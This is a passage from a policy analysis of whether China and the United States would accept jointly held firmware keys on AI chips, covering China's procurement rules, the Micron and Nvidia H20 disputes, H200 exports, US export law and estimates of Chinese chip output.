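In September 2014, China's banking regulator told banks to move to "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) technology, and that December it issued detailed rules with the industry ministry. According to Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the rules were meant to control three risks: a bank might lose the ability to find and manage faults in its own systems, it might outsource so much work that it could no longer do the work itself, or its systems might collapse if a supplier stopped providing repairs and upgrades.

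The rules covered more than 60 kinds of equipment and services, from cash machines to operating systems. By the end of 2019, 75% of the technology in use had to qualify as "secure and controllable". Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) lists filing source code among the requirements. According to iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*, a product could qualify if a company had developed it in China or had shown its source code to Chinese inspectors. Chen and colleagues thought a foreign supplier might also qualify by sharing its intellectual property in a joint venture, but they noted that the rules did not define the standard clearly.

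Foreign companies protested, and President Obama raised the matter with President Xi. In April 2015, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, told foreign trade groups that the two agencies had suspended the rules, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. The official said parts of the rules did not fit China's national principles. Foreign pressure had delayed the policy but had not changed its aim. The banking regulator promised to respect world trade rules but called better security in banking "completely necessary", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. That September, trade groups were still sending the regulator objections, including SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015).

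The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, gave the policy a firmer basis. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to submit purchases for government review if they might affect national security. Since 2020, the reviewers have also had to consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt supply.

As the law took effect, a CAC official said that "secure and controllable" and two similar phrases set the same three conditions. A supplier must not illegally take a customer's data through its product, illegally control the customer's equipment over a network, or exploit the customer's dependence, for example by withdrawing security support to force an upgrade. A governance key held only in Washington could threaten all three conditions.

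### The programme to replace foreign products

By 2019, a preference for Chinese products had become an order for government offices. That December, the Financial Times reported that the Communist Party's Central Office had told government offices and public institutions to replace foreign computers and software within three years. They had to replace 30% in 2020, 50% in 2021 and the last 20% in 2022. In September 2022, the agency that supervises state-owned companies issued Document 79. According to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, the document required state firms in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter.

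Officials also began publishing lists of what to buy instead. In December 2023, a state testing centre listed 18 general-purpose computer processors as "safe and reliable", all from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Beijing had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list for the first time.

Several of the Chinese processors used Arm or Intel-style designs that originated abroad. Beijing evidently cared more about who controlled the finished product than about where its design came from. But relying on foreign designs carries a risk. The American chipmaker AMD had licensed processor designs to a joint venture with a Chinese company, Hygon. In 2019 Washington put Hygon on a trade blacklist, and AMD said it would license no newer designs.

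Progress is hard to measure because state firms do not publish their quarterly reports. The work was evidently unfinished at the 2022 deadline, since officials were still writing rules a year later to steer government buyers away from Intel and AMD processors. Intel still earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023, although that figure includes chips in computers that were then exported.

### The restriction on Micron

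The CAC opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023, and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) calls this the first full review of an American chip company. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and some removed chips they had already installed. Companies outside the ban became wary too. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered.

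The CAC said it had found serious security problems but published no technical evidence of them. Many observers saw the decision as retaliation because Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools five months before the review began. Micron was also a convenient target, since buyers could get similar memory from South Korea. The case shows how quickly a Chinese security finding can shut out a supplier, but it provides little evidence about whether Beijing had found a real danger.

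### The H20 and its alleged kill switch

Nvidia's H20 chip is a case much closer to governance keys. Nvidia designed the chip for China and gave it less computing power than its best products to comply with American export controls. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. By then, members of Congress had proposed that exported AI chips be able to verify their location, and the White House had said it would explore the idea.

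On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that makers of foreign chips could build in backdoors and control devices remotely with a special signal. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20 and submit supporting evidence. In its notice, which Geopolitechs translates in full, the CAC cited the American proposals for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was already mature. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), presented the summons as a way to protect Chinese users' data.

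American talk about governing chips had therefore become part of Beijing's case against buying them. This complicates negotiations over joint custody, because even a published design for a shared key could increase Chinese suspicion of the chips already on sale.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs notes that the likely fines for a company were no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A failed security review, like Micron's, would have been far more serious. The CAC is not known to have opened a review or published any finding about the H20.

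Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. The next day, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary that questioned how Nvidia could be trusted and called on the company to produce convincing proof, without explaining what proof would be enough. Nvidia's denial could be true even if the company holds firmware keys that might let it add a kill switch later. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, said a backdoor is technically possible because Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data.

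In its longer statement that August, Nvidia compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Two American agencies each held half of the key to every Clipper chip, so neither could read messages alone. Users still distrusted it because one government held both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could block the government's access by guessing a 16-bit check value, usually in less than an hour. Splitting a key between rival governments would help with the distrust but wouldn't fix that kind of flaw.

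### Guidance against buying Nvidia's chips

Within weeks, Beijing went from asking questions about Nvidia's H20 chip to discouraging its use. An account linked to China's state broadcaster argued that the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it (The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*). Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that authorities sent notices to a range of firms, warning most strongly against using H20s for government or national security work.

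In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia product made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Two months later, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on the more advanced projects case by case.

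### Licensed chips that stayed in Hong Kong

Washington's next offer was much better, but this time most of the resistance came from Beijing. In January 2026, Washington eased its export rules for the H200, a far more capable chip than the H20, and later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, puts the limit at 75,000 chips for each company, or up to 750,000 in total.

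In July, Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was then preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that each company would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. Analysts described the change as a temporary way to relieve a shortage of chips for training models while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

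In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s (Reuters, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Stan wrote in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, which was true of large shipments but not of these small ones.

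By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

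The figures of 600,000 chips and $2.4 billion are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all the chips that quarter, $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 each. At a more plausible $30,000 each, it would buy 80,000. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate was too high. Either way, China admitted far fewer chips than the United States had licensed.

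### Security motives and industrial ones

Chinese officials have a real security concern. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described American agencies planting code in exported technology, and China's "secure and controllable" rules followed about a year later. The H20 guidance was strictest for government and national security work, as one would expect if officials feared sabotage or spying. American politicians were also openly asking for tracking functions in exported chips.

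Other decisions fit an industrial motive better. Officials who were certain that Nvidia's chips had a kill switch would have little reason to ask whether a Chinese substitute was good enough, or to prefer that Chinese companies keep their H200s abroad, where American agencies could reach them more easily. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500. Companies would be unlikely to place orders worth over $35 billion if they expected Beijing to reject the cards as dangerous, although the orders do not show that Beijing has approved the imports.

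The timing of the H20 summons leaves China's motive unclear. It came soon after the American proposals for tracking, but also after two members of Trump's cabinet said publicly that selling the H20 could slow Huawei's growth in China. Chinese officials would have wanted to discourage sales whether they feared a backdoor or wanted to protect Huawei. Another Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times, Chen Kai, predicted that companies using Chinese chips would win in the end.

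Beijing's plan to reserve Nvidia's chips mostly for training is also open to both readings. AsiaOne reports, citing The Information, that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This gives Chinese chipmakers a large market for work their chips can already do. It also limits the damage if Washington cuts off supply or support, because delaying a new model is less disruptive than losing a service that millions of people use every day.

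Since 2014, Beijing has treated an interrupted supply of foreign technology as a security risk in its own right and has sought to reduce it by building up Chinese industry, so its security and industrial motives overlap. American policy has repeatedly confirmed the risk. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the export controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, and that the later hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with that drive. A trustworthy shared key might satisfy Beijing if it mainly feared backdoors, but might make the problem worse if it mainly fears dependence.

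### What Chinese officials and scholars have said about verification

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, treats foreign control of supply as a safety problem. One of the AI risks it lists is that some countries will use unilateral restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 likewise opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Both texts allow for international rules, but neither mentions shared control of chips.

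Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported verification in general. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, signed a statement in Venice in September 2024 with Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The statement called for research into ways to check safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. But they signed as individuals, and few Chinese scholars are known to have written about governance keys. Most Chinese commentary on the H20 came from columnists and state media, who treated hardware controls as an American threat.

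China's record on arms control is mixed. It declined to join the United States and Russia in nuclear talks in 2020, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. Chinese strategists have long held that openness is more dangerous for the weaker side, and a government that believes it is behind in AI chips could easily apply the same reasoning. But China has accepted inspections under the global ban on chemical weapons. It also hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty, and they send digitally signed data abroad. The stations are a modest precedent for a verification-only key, with the important difference that China operates them itself.

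### Whether a share in the keys would change Beijing's view

Joint signing would give Beijing much of what it asked for in 2014, because it would have grounds to demand the source code and could block updates it distrusted.

The nearest example of a foreign company giving up some control is a special edition of Windows 10 that Microsoft developed with a Chinese state-owned electronics group and announced in 2017. Chinese government customers could manage its updates and the diagnostic data it sent, and use their own encryption. Two years later, the party's directive still required government offices to replace foreign software, and the operating systems on the approved list of December 2023 were all Chinese. Control over updates was evidently not enough to secure Windows a lasting place in Chinese government offices. But Microsoft's offer was much smaller than joint custody would be, because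 Microsoft still wrote the code and Beijing gained no power over computers in the United States.

The three conditions the CAC official set out in 2017 are a rough test of what Beijing would gain. The last column covers the case where both governments must renew each chip's permission to run.

| What the customer should keep | Nvidia alone holds the keys | Shared verification-only key | Shared enforcement-capable key |
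|---|---|---|---|
| Control of its data | New firmware could collect it | Agreed reports leave the chip, and their signatures could hide more | As with verification, and the device must also read the work it polices |
| Control of its equipment | New firmware could restrict the chip | The chip keeps running, provided its owner can refuse updates | Beijing can block new restrictions |
| Freedom from pressure through dependence | Washington can stop sales, but installed chips keep running | The same | Washington can also stop installed chips by refusing to renew |

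An enforcement-capable key would therefore leave Beijing less exposed to sabotage but more dependent on Washington. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026, those already in Chinese data centres were unaffected. If they had needed a licence that both governments had to renew, Washington could have stopped them too. Beijing could respond by stopping chips in the United States under the same scheme, and it might consider that a fair exchange if it values leverage over Washington. But nothing in its record since 2014 suggests that it would willingly let a foreign government decide whether computers in China keep working.

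Access to better chips is the most obvious reward Washington could offer, and Chinese companies clearly want them. By the end of October 2026, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. In November, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said this would probably delay training of Tencent's next models. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told the Associated Press that Chinese AI firms were still "heavily dependent" on Nvidia's most advanced chips (ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)).

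However, Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to buy the chips. In 2026, Washington offered up to 750,000 H200s without a shared key, and The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000. Since Beijing already limits purchases of chips of this quality without an American veto over them, it seems unlikely to accept them with one. Newer chips might tempt it more, especially while Chinese factories cannot match them, but they would also make China more dependent.

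Inspection is also an obstacle because reports could expose smuggled chips and their users. In January 2024, Reuters found tender documents showing that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in small numbers. Beijing would not want American inspectors to identify those chips. It could avoid this by running military work on Chinese chips outside the scheme, as the Ministry of State Security's advice on sensitive posts suggests.

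Beijing's answer would probably depend on whose chips the keys governed. On Nvidia's chips, a second signature would give Beijing power it now lacks, and it would lose fairly little from a verification-only key that owners could refuse to update. On Huawei's Ascend chips, the same arrangement would give an American official a say over firmware that China now controls entirely. Beijing has spent more than ten years and a great deal of money trying to escape that kind of foreign control.

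## Whether Washington would let Beijing sign for American chips

Requiring a second signature from Beijing would mean Washington giving up some of its power over Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can now repair its firmware without asking any foreign government, but under joint custody it would need Chinese approval for each release. The same chips run American companies' models, federal agencies' systems and perhaps some weapons. No American official is known to have considered such an arrangement, but Washington's many rules on American chips abroad and Chinese-controlled equipment at home give a fair idea of how it would respond.

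### Three scopes with very different costs

How much Washington would lose depends on which chips the shared keys cover. Suppose researchers find a flaw in Nvidia's firmware that lets thieves copy AI models, and Beijing refuses to sign Nvidia's fix.

| Chips under shared keys | Who stays exposed to the flaw | What Washington could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips exported to China | Data centres in China | Trustworthy reports about American chips in China |
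| All exported chips | Also data centres in allied and neutral countries | Reports from every country that buys American chips |
| All chips, including those at home | Also American companies, agencies and any weapons that use the chips | A way to prove its own restraint, and so to ask Beijing for the same |

Nvidia could fairly easily limit the scheme to chips made for China, because it fuses the keys that check firmware into each chip during manufacture and could give those chips different keys. This would still create a security risk in the United States. The H20, for example, shares its basic architecture with the H100, so Chinese engineers who reviewed the H20's source code would probably be reading much of the code that protects American data centres. If they found a flaw, they could keep it secret and use it in an attack.

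If the scheme covered every exported chip, a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Tokyo would depend on Beijing for repairs to American equipment. Washington would have to persuade their governments to accept this or risk losing the sales.

Washington would find it hardest to accept an arrangement that covered chips in the United States. But a cap on training runs would mean little to Beijing if it applied only to American chips in China, so the version Washington could most easily accept would do the least to make an agreement possible. Washington could exempt military and intelligence systems, but Beijing would expect it to hide any forbidden training run in the exempt data centres.

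### Where policy stands in December 2026

Congress is close to passing three measures that would tighten American control over chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone had diverted them to a forbidden country. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic inspections of the buyer's data centre would also count, so the law might not change the chips at all.

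The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines.

Supporters want all three measures in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three measures, and Faisal reports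 that his was the last approval needed. Two days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* said that Congress would probably pass them by year's end.

None of the three is law yet, and the White House could still object. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. But if the AI Overwatch Act passes, Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China until at least mid-2028. A scheme limited to exports to China would then cover only older chips.

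The Commerce Department has already acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. A rule of 16 November 2026 from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

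Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company.

The rule relies mostly on exporters and data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners. Signed reports from the chips could be used to check some of this information, so Washington has a growing use for a verification-only key. But it would want to hold that key alone, because the tracking is meant to catch chips on their way to China. A Chinese co-signer could refuse to approve better tracking firmware, and Commerce might then struggle to certify that the mechanism was reliable enough to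 satisfy the Chip Security Act.

The American officials who talk to Beijing about AI may not support sharing the keys. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the AI incident channel to Chinese officials two months earlier. He evidently sees no conflict between talking to Beijing about AI risks and limiting its access to computing power.

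President Trump has been less consistent. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that on the day the rule came out, he described a split between two departments in his government: "One wants to be friendly with China and one wants to have a blowup". He called both views acceptable.

### Nvidia's objections and its weaker position

Nvidia objects to kill switches whoever controls them. In its August 2025 statement, it distinguished them from optional features that the user controls, such as "find my phone". Its objection would still apply if the United States and China jointly held a key capable of enforcement, because the two governments would control the feature and the chip's owner could not turn it off.

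Nvidia has also resisted tracking. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws* (2026) quotes a former congressional staff member who considered Nvidia the biggest opponent of both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

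In private, Nvidia seems to have been more confident. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said of the idea, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in showing that the bill would work.

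Nvidia's later conduct supports him, though. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The requirement shows Nvidia considers monitoring practical for ordinary customers, but it is weaker evidence that the tool could withstand a government determined to deceive it.

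Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. These might be ordinary legal permits, but if the chips themselves enforced them, Washington would gain a key it could use for enforcement and Beijing would have no share in it. Building this system would require engineers to develop much of the technology that joint custody needs, but it would also give Chinese officials better grounds for the suspicions they raised about the H20.

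Nvidia's influence in Congress has fallen sharply since early November. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American investigators are examining whether some of those chips went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

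Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had never shared sensitive information with her and did not believe she was a spy. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible.

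Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been the main advocates of selling chips to China as a strategy, and that momentum was now shifting towards tighter controls. Scott's opening remarks at the hearing fit this view. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door must be shut and locked, and "The key must be thrown away" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

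Huang still has the president's support. Trump publicly called for his return, and Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated him unanimously after hearing from senior government officials. But the scandal has weakened Huang in Congress, where he had been a powerful opponent of chip controls. It did so by making almost any Chinese connection to American chips look dangerous, which also makes a Chinese signature harder to defend.

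### How Washington treats Chinese control at home

American regulators have spent years removing equipment that Beijing might be able to control, usually without proving that Beijing had controlled it. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, revoked China Telecom's permission to operate in the United States. It reasoned that Beijing could force the company to spy on, disrupt or misroute American communications. Congress has set aside nearly $5 billion to help mostly small carriers remove equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2022 the FCC stopped approving new equipment from both companies.

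The Commerce Department applied the same reasoning to cars in January 2025. Its connected-vehicle rule bans certain Chinese and Russian software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year, and certain hardware from 2030. The rule covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software that lets it drive itself. Commerce said a foreign government could otherwise collect sensitive data through the cars or take control of them remotely.

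These reasons are close to the Chinese internet regulator's reasons for wanting "secure and controllable" technology. Each government has concluded that a rival's legal power over a supplier is dangerous even if no one has found a backdoor.

The bans are an imperfect guide to joint custody because they deal with companies that Beijing might order to insert harmful code. A Chinese co-signer could not insert such code alone, since every update would also need an American signature. It could, however, refuse to sign updates, which would leave American chips running with old flaws or, if their firmware expired, stop them from working. No American rule deals with a foreign veto of this kind, but officials who reject Chinese modems in cars are unlikely to accept a Chinese veto over the chips in a Pentagon data centre.

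Washington has also rejected a Chinese-owned company's offer to submit to inspection. In 2022 TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, proposed letting the American software company Oracle review its source code and letting the US government shut the app down if TikTok broke the agreement. The Justice Department later argued that the government could not adequately monitor compliance. It noted that Oracle had estimated it would take three years to review TikTok's roughly 2 billion lines of code. Congress instead passed a law in 2024 to force a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the American business under the deal that followed in January 2026.

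AI could now review that code far faster, and the firmware for a small guarantee processor would be much shorter. Confirming that a device is running the code reviewers saw is harder. Britain had inspected Huawei's code at a dedicated centre since 2010, but in 2019 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because engineers could not reliably match the finished software to the source code. British officials did not blame the Chinese state for the faults they found. A year later, after new American sanctions on Huawei, Britain ordered the company's equipment removed from its 5G networks.

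The vehicle rule exempts open-source software, even if Chinese programmers wrote some of it, as long as anyone can read, change and share the code. American officials therefore accept that code open to everyone is less dangerous than code that a rival's company keeps secret. But the exemption gives nobody in Beijing the power to approve or block an update.

### What export control law would say

American law would probably do little to restrict the Chinese key itself. Beijing could create its own pair of keys and send only the public half to the people who assemble the chips. The secret half would never be in the United States, so there would be nothing to export.

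American export rules would become an obstacle once Chinese engineers asked to see what they were signing, because the rules cover software and technical information as well as chips. Showing controlled source code to a visiting Chinese engineer in California counts as exporting it to China. The engineers would also need the chip's confidential design, which is among Nvidia's most valuable information, to rule out a hidden switch. The Commerce Department could license these transfers, but it would have to justify sharing the designs of chips that it would not let China buy.

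Nvidia could get around this by publishing its firmware, because export rules generally do not apply to code that anyone can download. Chinese engineers could then read it without a licence, but so could everyone else, and Nvidia would lose some of its trade secrets. A separate guarantee processor with an open design would avoid most of this loss, although Beijing would still have to worry about switches in the AI chip beside it.

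Washington has faced a similar choice over the code locks on nuclear weapons. In November 2007 the New York Times reported that the Bush administration had considered giving Pakistan these locks but decided not to because of legal restrictions. Some officials also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. It also reported that the same fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing the technology with China in the early 1990s. Pakistan suspected that American locks might contain a secret kill switch.

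Washington refused to share its warhead locks with Beijing, even though safer locks on Chinese warheads would have benefited the United States and sharing them would have given Beijing no power over American warheads. Joint custody of chip keys would require a much larger concession, although an open design made for the purpose would reveal less than a lock taken from the American arsenal.

### Why a leading country might still agree

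A government might give up some control over its own chips if it received enough assurance about its rival's. Suppose American officials became convinced that either country could soon build an AI system that nobody could control. Enforcing American rules on American chips would then do little to reassure them, because the danger could come from a laboratory in Shenzhen. Giving China a veto over chips in the United States might be a reasonable exchange for an American veto over chips in China.

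The most detailed proposal of this kind is the draft treaty to prevent premature superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Its supporters think the danger would justify these measures, but they are researchers outside government.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to an article in Reason that November, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and wants the next Congress to make the narrower ban a priority. Neither ban is law. An American ban would not stop Chinese laboratories, so its supporters would have good reason to want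 a way to check on them, but that does not require a Chinese signature on American firmware.

The United States has offered before to give up control of a powerful technology in exchange for assurance about how other countries would use it. In June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, its envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Washington would dispose of its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

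Two facts about that offer are discouraging for joint custody. Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, so Washington was offering to share control with an international body in which its allies had a majority and Moscow could not block penalties. And less than two months after his speech, while the offer still stood, President Truman signed an act of Congress that stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

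Theory also suggests that Washington is unlikely to agree while it believes it is ahead. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state with a high enough chance of winning a race would rather race than join an agreement. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, says the November rule will help protect America's lead in AI. Officials who see that lead as their main source of safety have little reason to give it up for the assurance an agreement would offer.

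### Who would have to consent

The president could offer Beijing a pilot scheme on a few exported chips without a new law from Congress, because he conducts foreign policy and his officials run the export licensing system. Trump might be more willing than most presidents to make such an offer, since he has often treated chips as something to bargain with. But he has also opposed joint rules on AI, and a later president could cancel any deal he made.

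A scheme that covered chips inside the United States would almost certainly need approval from Congress. A 1961 law bars the executive from limiting American armaments in a "militarily significant" way without either a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or an ordinary law passed by both houses. Lawyers could argue over whether an AI chip is an armament, and that argument would be hard to avoid if the keys covered chips inside weapons. Neither route looks open, because members of both parties are now competing to keep chips away from China.

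Commerce would also have to exempt the chips' firmware from one of its own powers. A 2019 executive order, the basis for the vehicle rule, lets the department block technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control if the technology creates an undue risk of sabotage. A future commerce secretary could plausibly use the order against firmware that needed Beijing's approval.

Chipmakers would have to load Beijing's public key into their products. They could refuse unless a law compelled them, and they would worry about losing customers to a supplier whose chips only the customer controlled. Nvidia, which has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, might be more willing if the scheme reopened the Chinese market.

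A serious AI accident could change minds quickly, especially if it harmed Americans and people in both governments believed the next one would be worse. A Chinese lead in AI could do the same more slowly, because Washington would have less control to lose and more to gain from limits on its rival. Beijing could also move first by offering to require an American signature on Huawei's firmware. Congress would find it much harder to dismiss joint custody as a gift to China if American officials could also block changes to Chinese chips.

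Even then, Washington could get the same assurance with smaller concessions. Each side could use monitors outside the chip to learn a good deal about the other's training runs. Each government could also lock a commitment into its own chips and let the other check it. Neither method would require a foreign signature on anyone's firmware. An American president who wanted an agreement with China would probably try both before asking Congress to let Beijing sign firmware for the Pentagon's chips.

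## How much of China's new computing power a shared key would reach

A key shared by both governments would govern only the chips designed to work with it. Its reach is the share of China's new computing power that comes from those chips. If Nvidia's chips worked with the key and Huawei's did not, that share would depend on how many chips China makes, how many it buys or smuggles in, and how much computing it rents abroad. China publishes few of these numbers, so outside analysts must infer them.

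### China's output in 2026

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. To compare different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about half an H100. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the share is no more than 6%.

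Epoch AI got its figure of 1.5 million by calculating how many chips Huawei's memory supplies could support. Half the chips use ordinary, slower memory. Another 430,000 are an older model that uses foreign memory, some of it smuggled. The remaining 320,000 use faster memory, mostly from Chinese factories. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but the breakdown is less certain.

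The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Huawei makes much less, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cited this estimate in Senate testimony in June 2026. The B300, a Blackwell chip, is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. At that ratio, the estimate equals about 140,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

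Cambricon is probably Huawei's largest specialist rival. JP Morgan analysts expected it to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from its manufacturer in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Cambricon's own target was 500,000 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) gives a total of 3.5 million chips for all Chinese companies, about a million of them made overseas.

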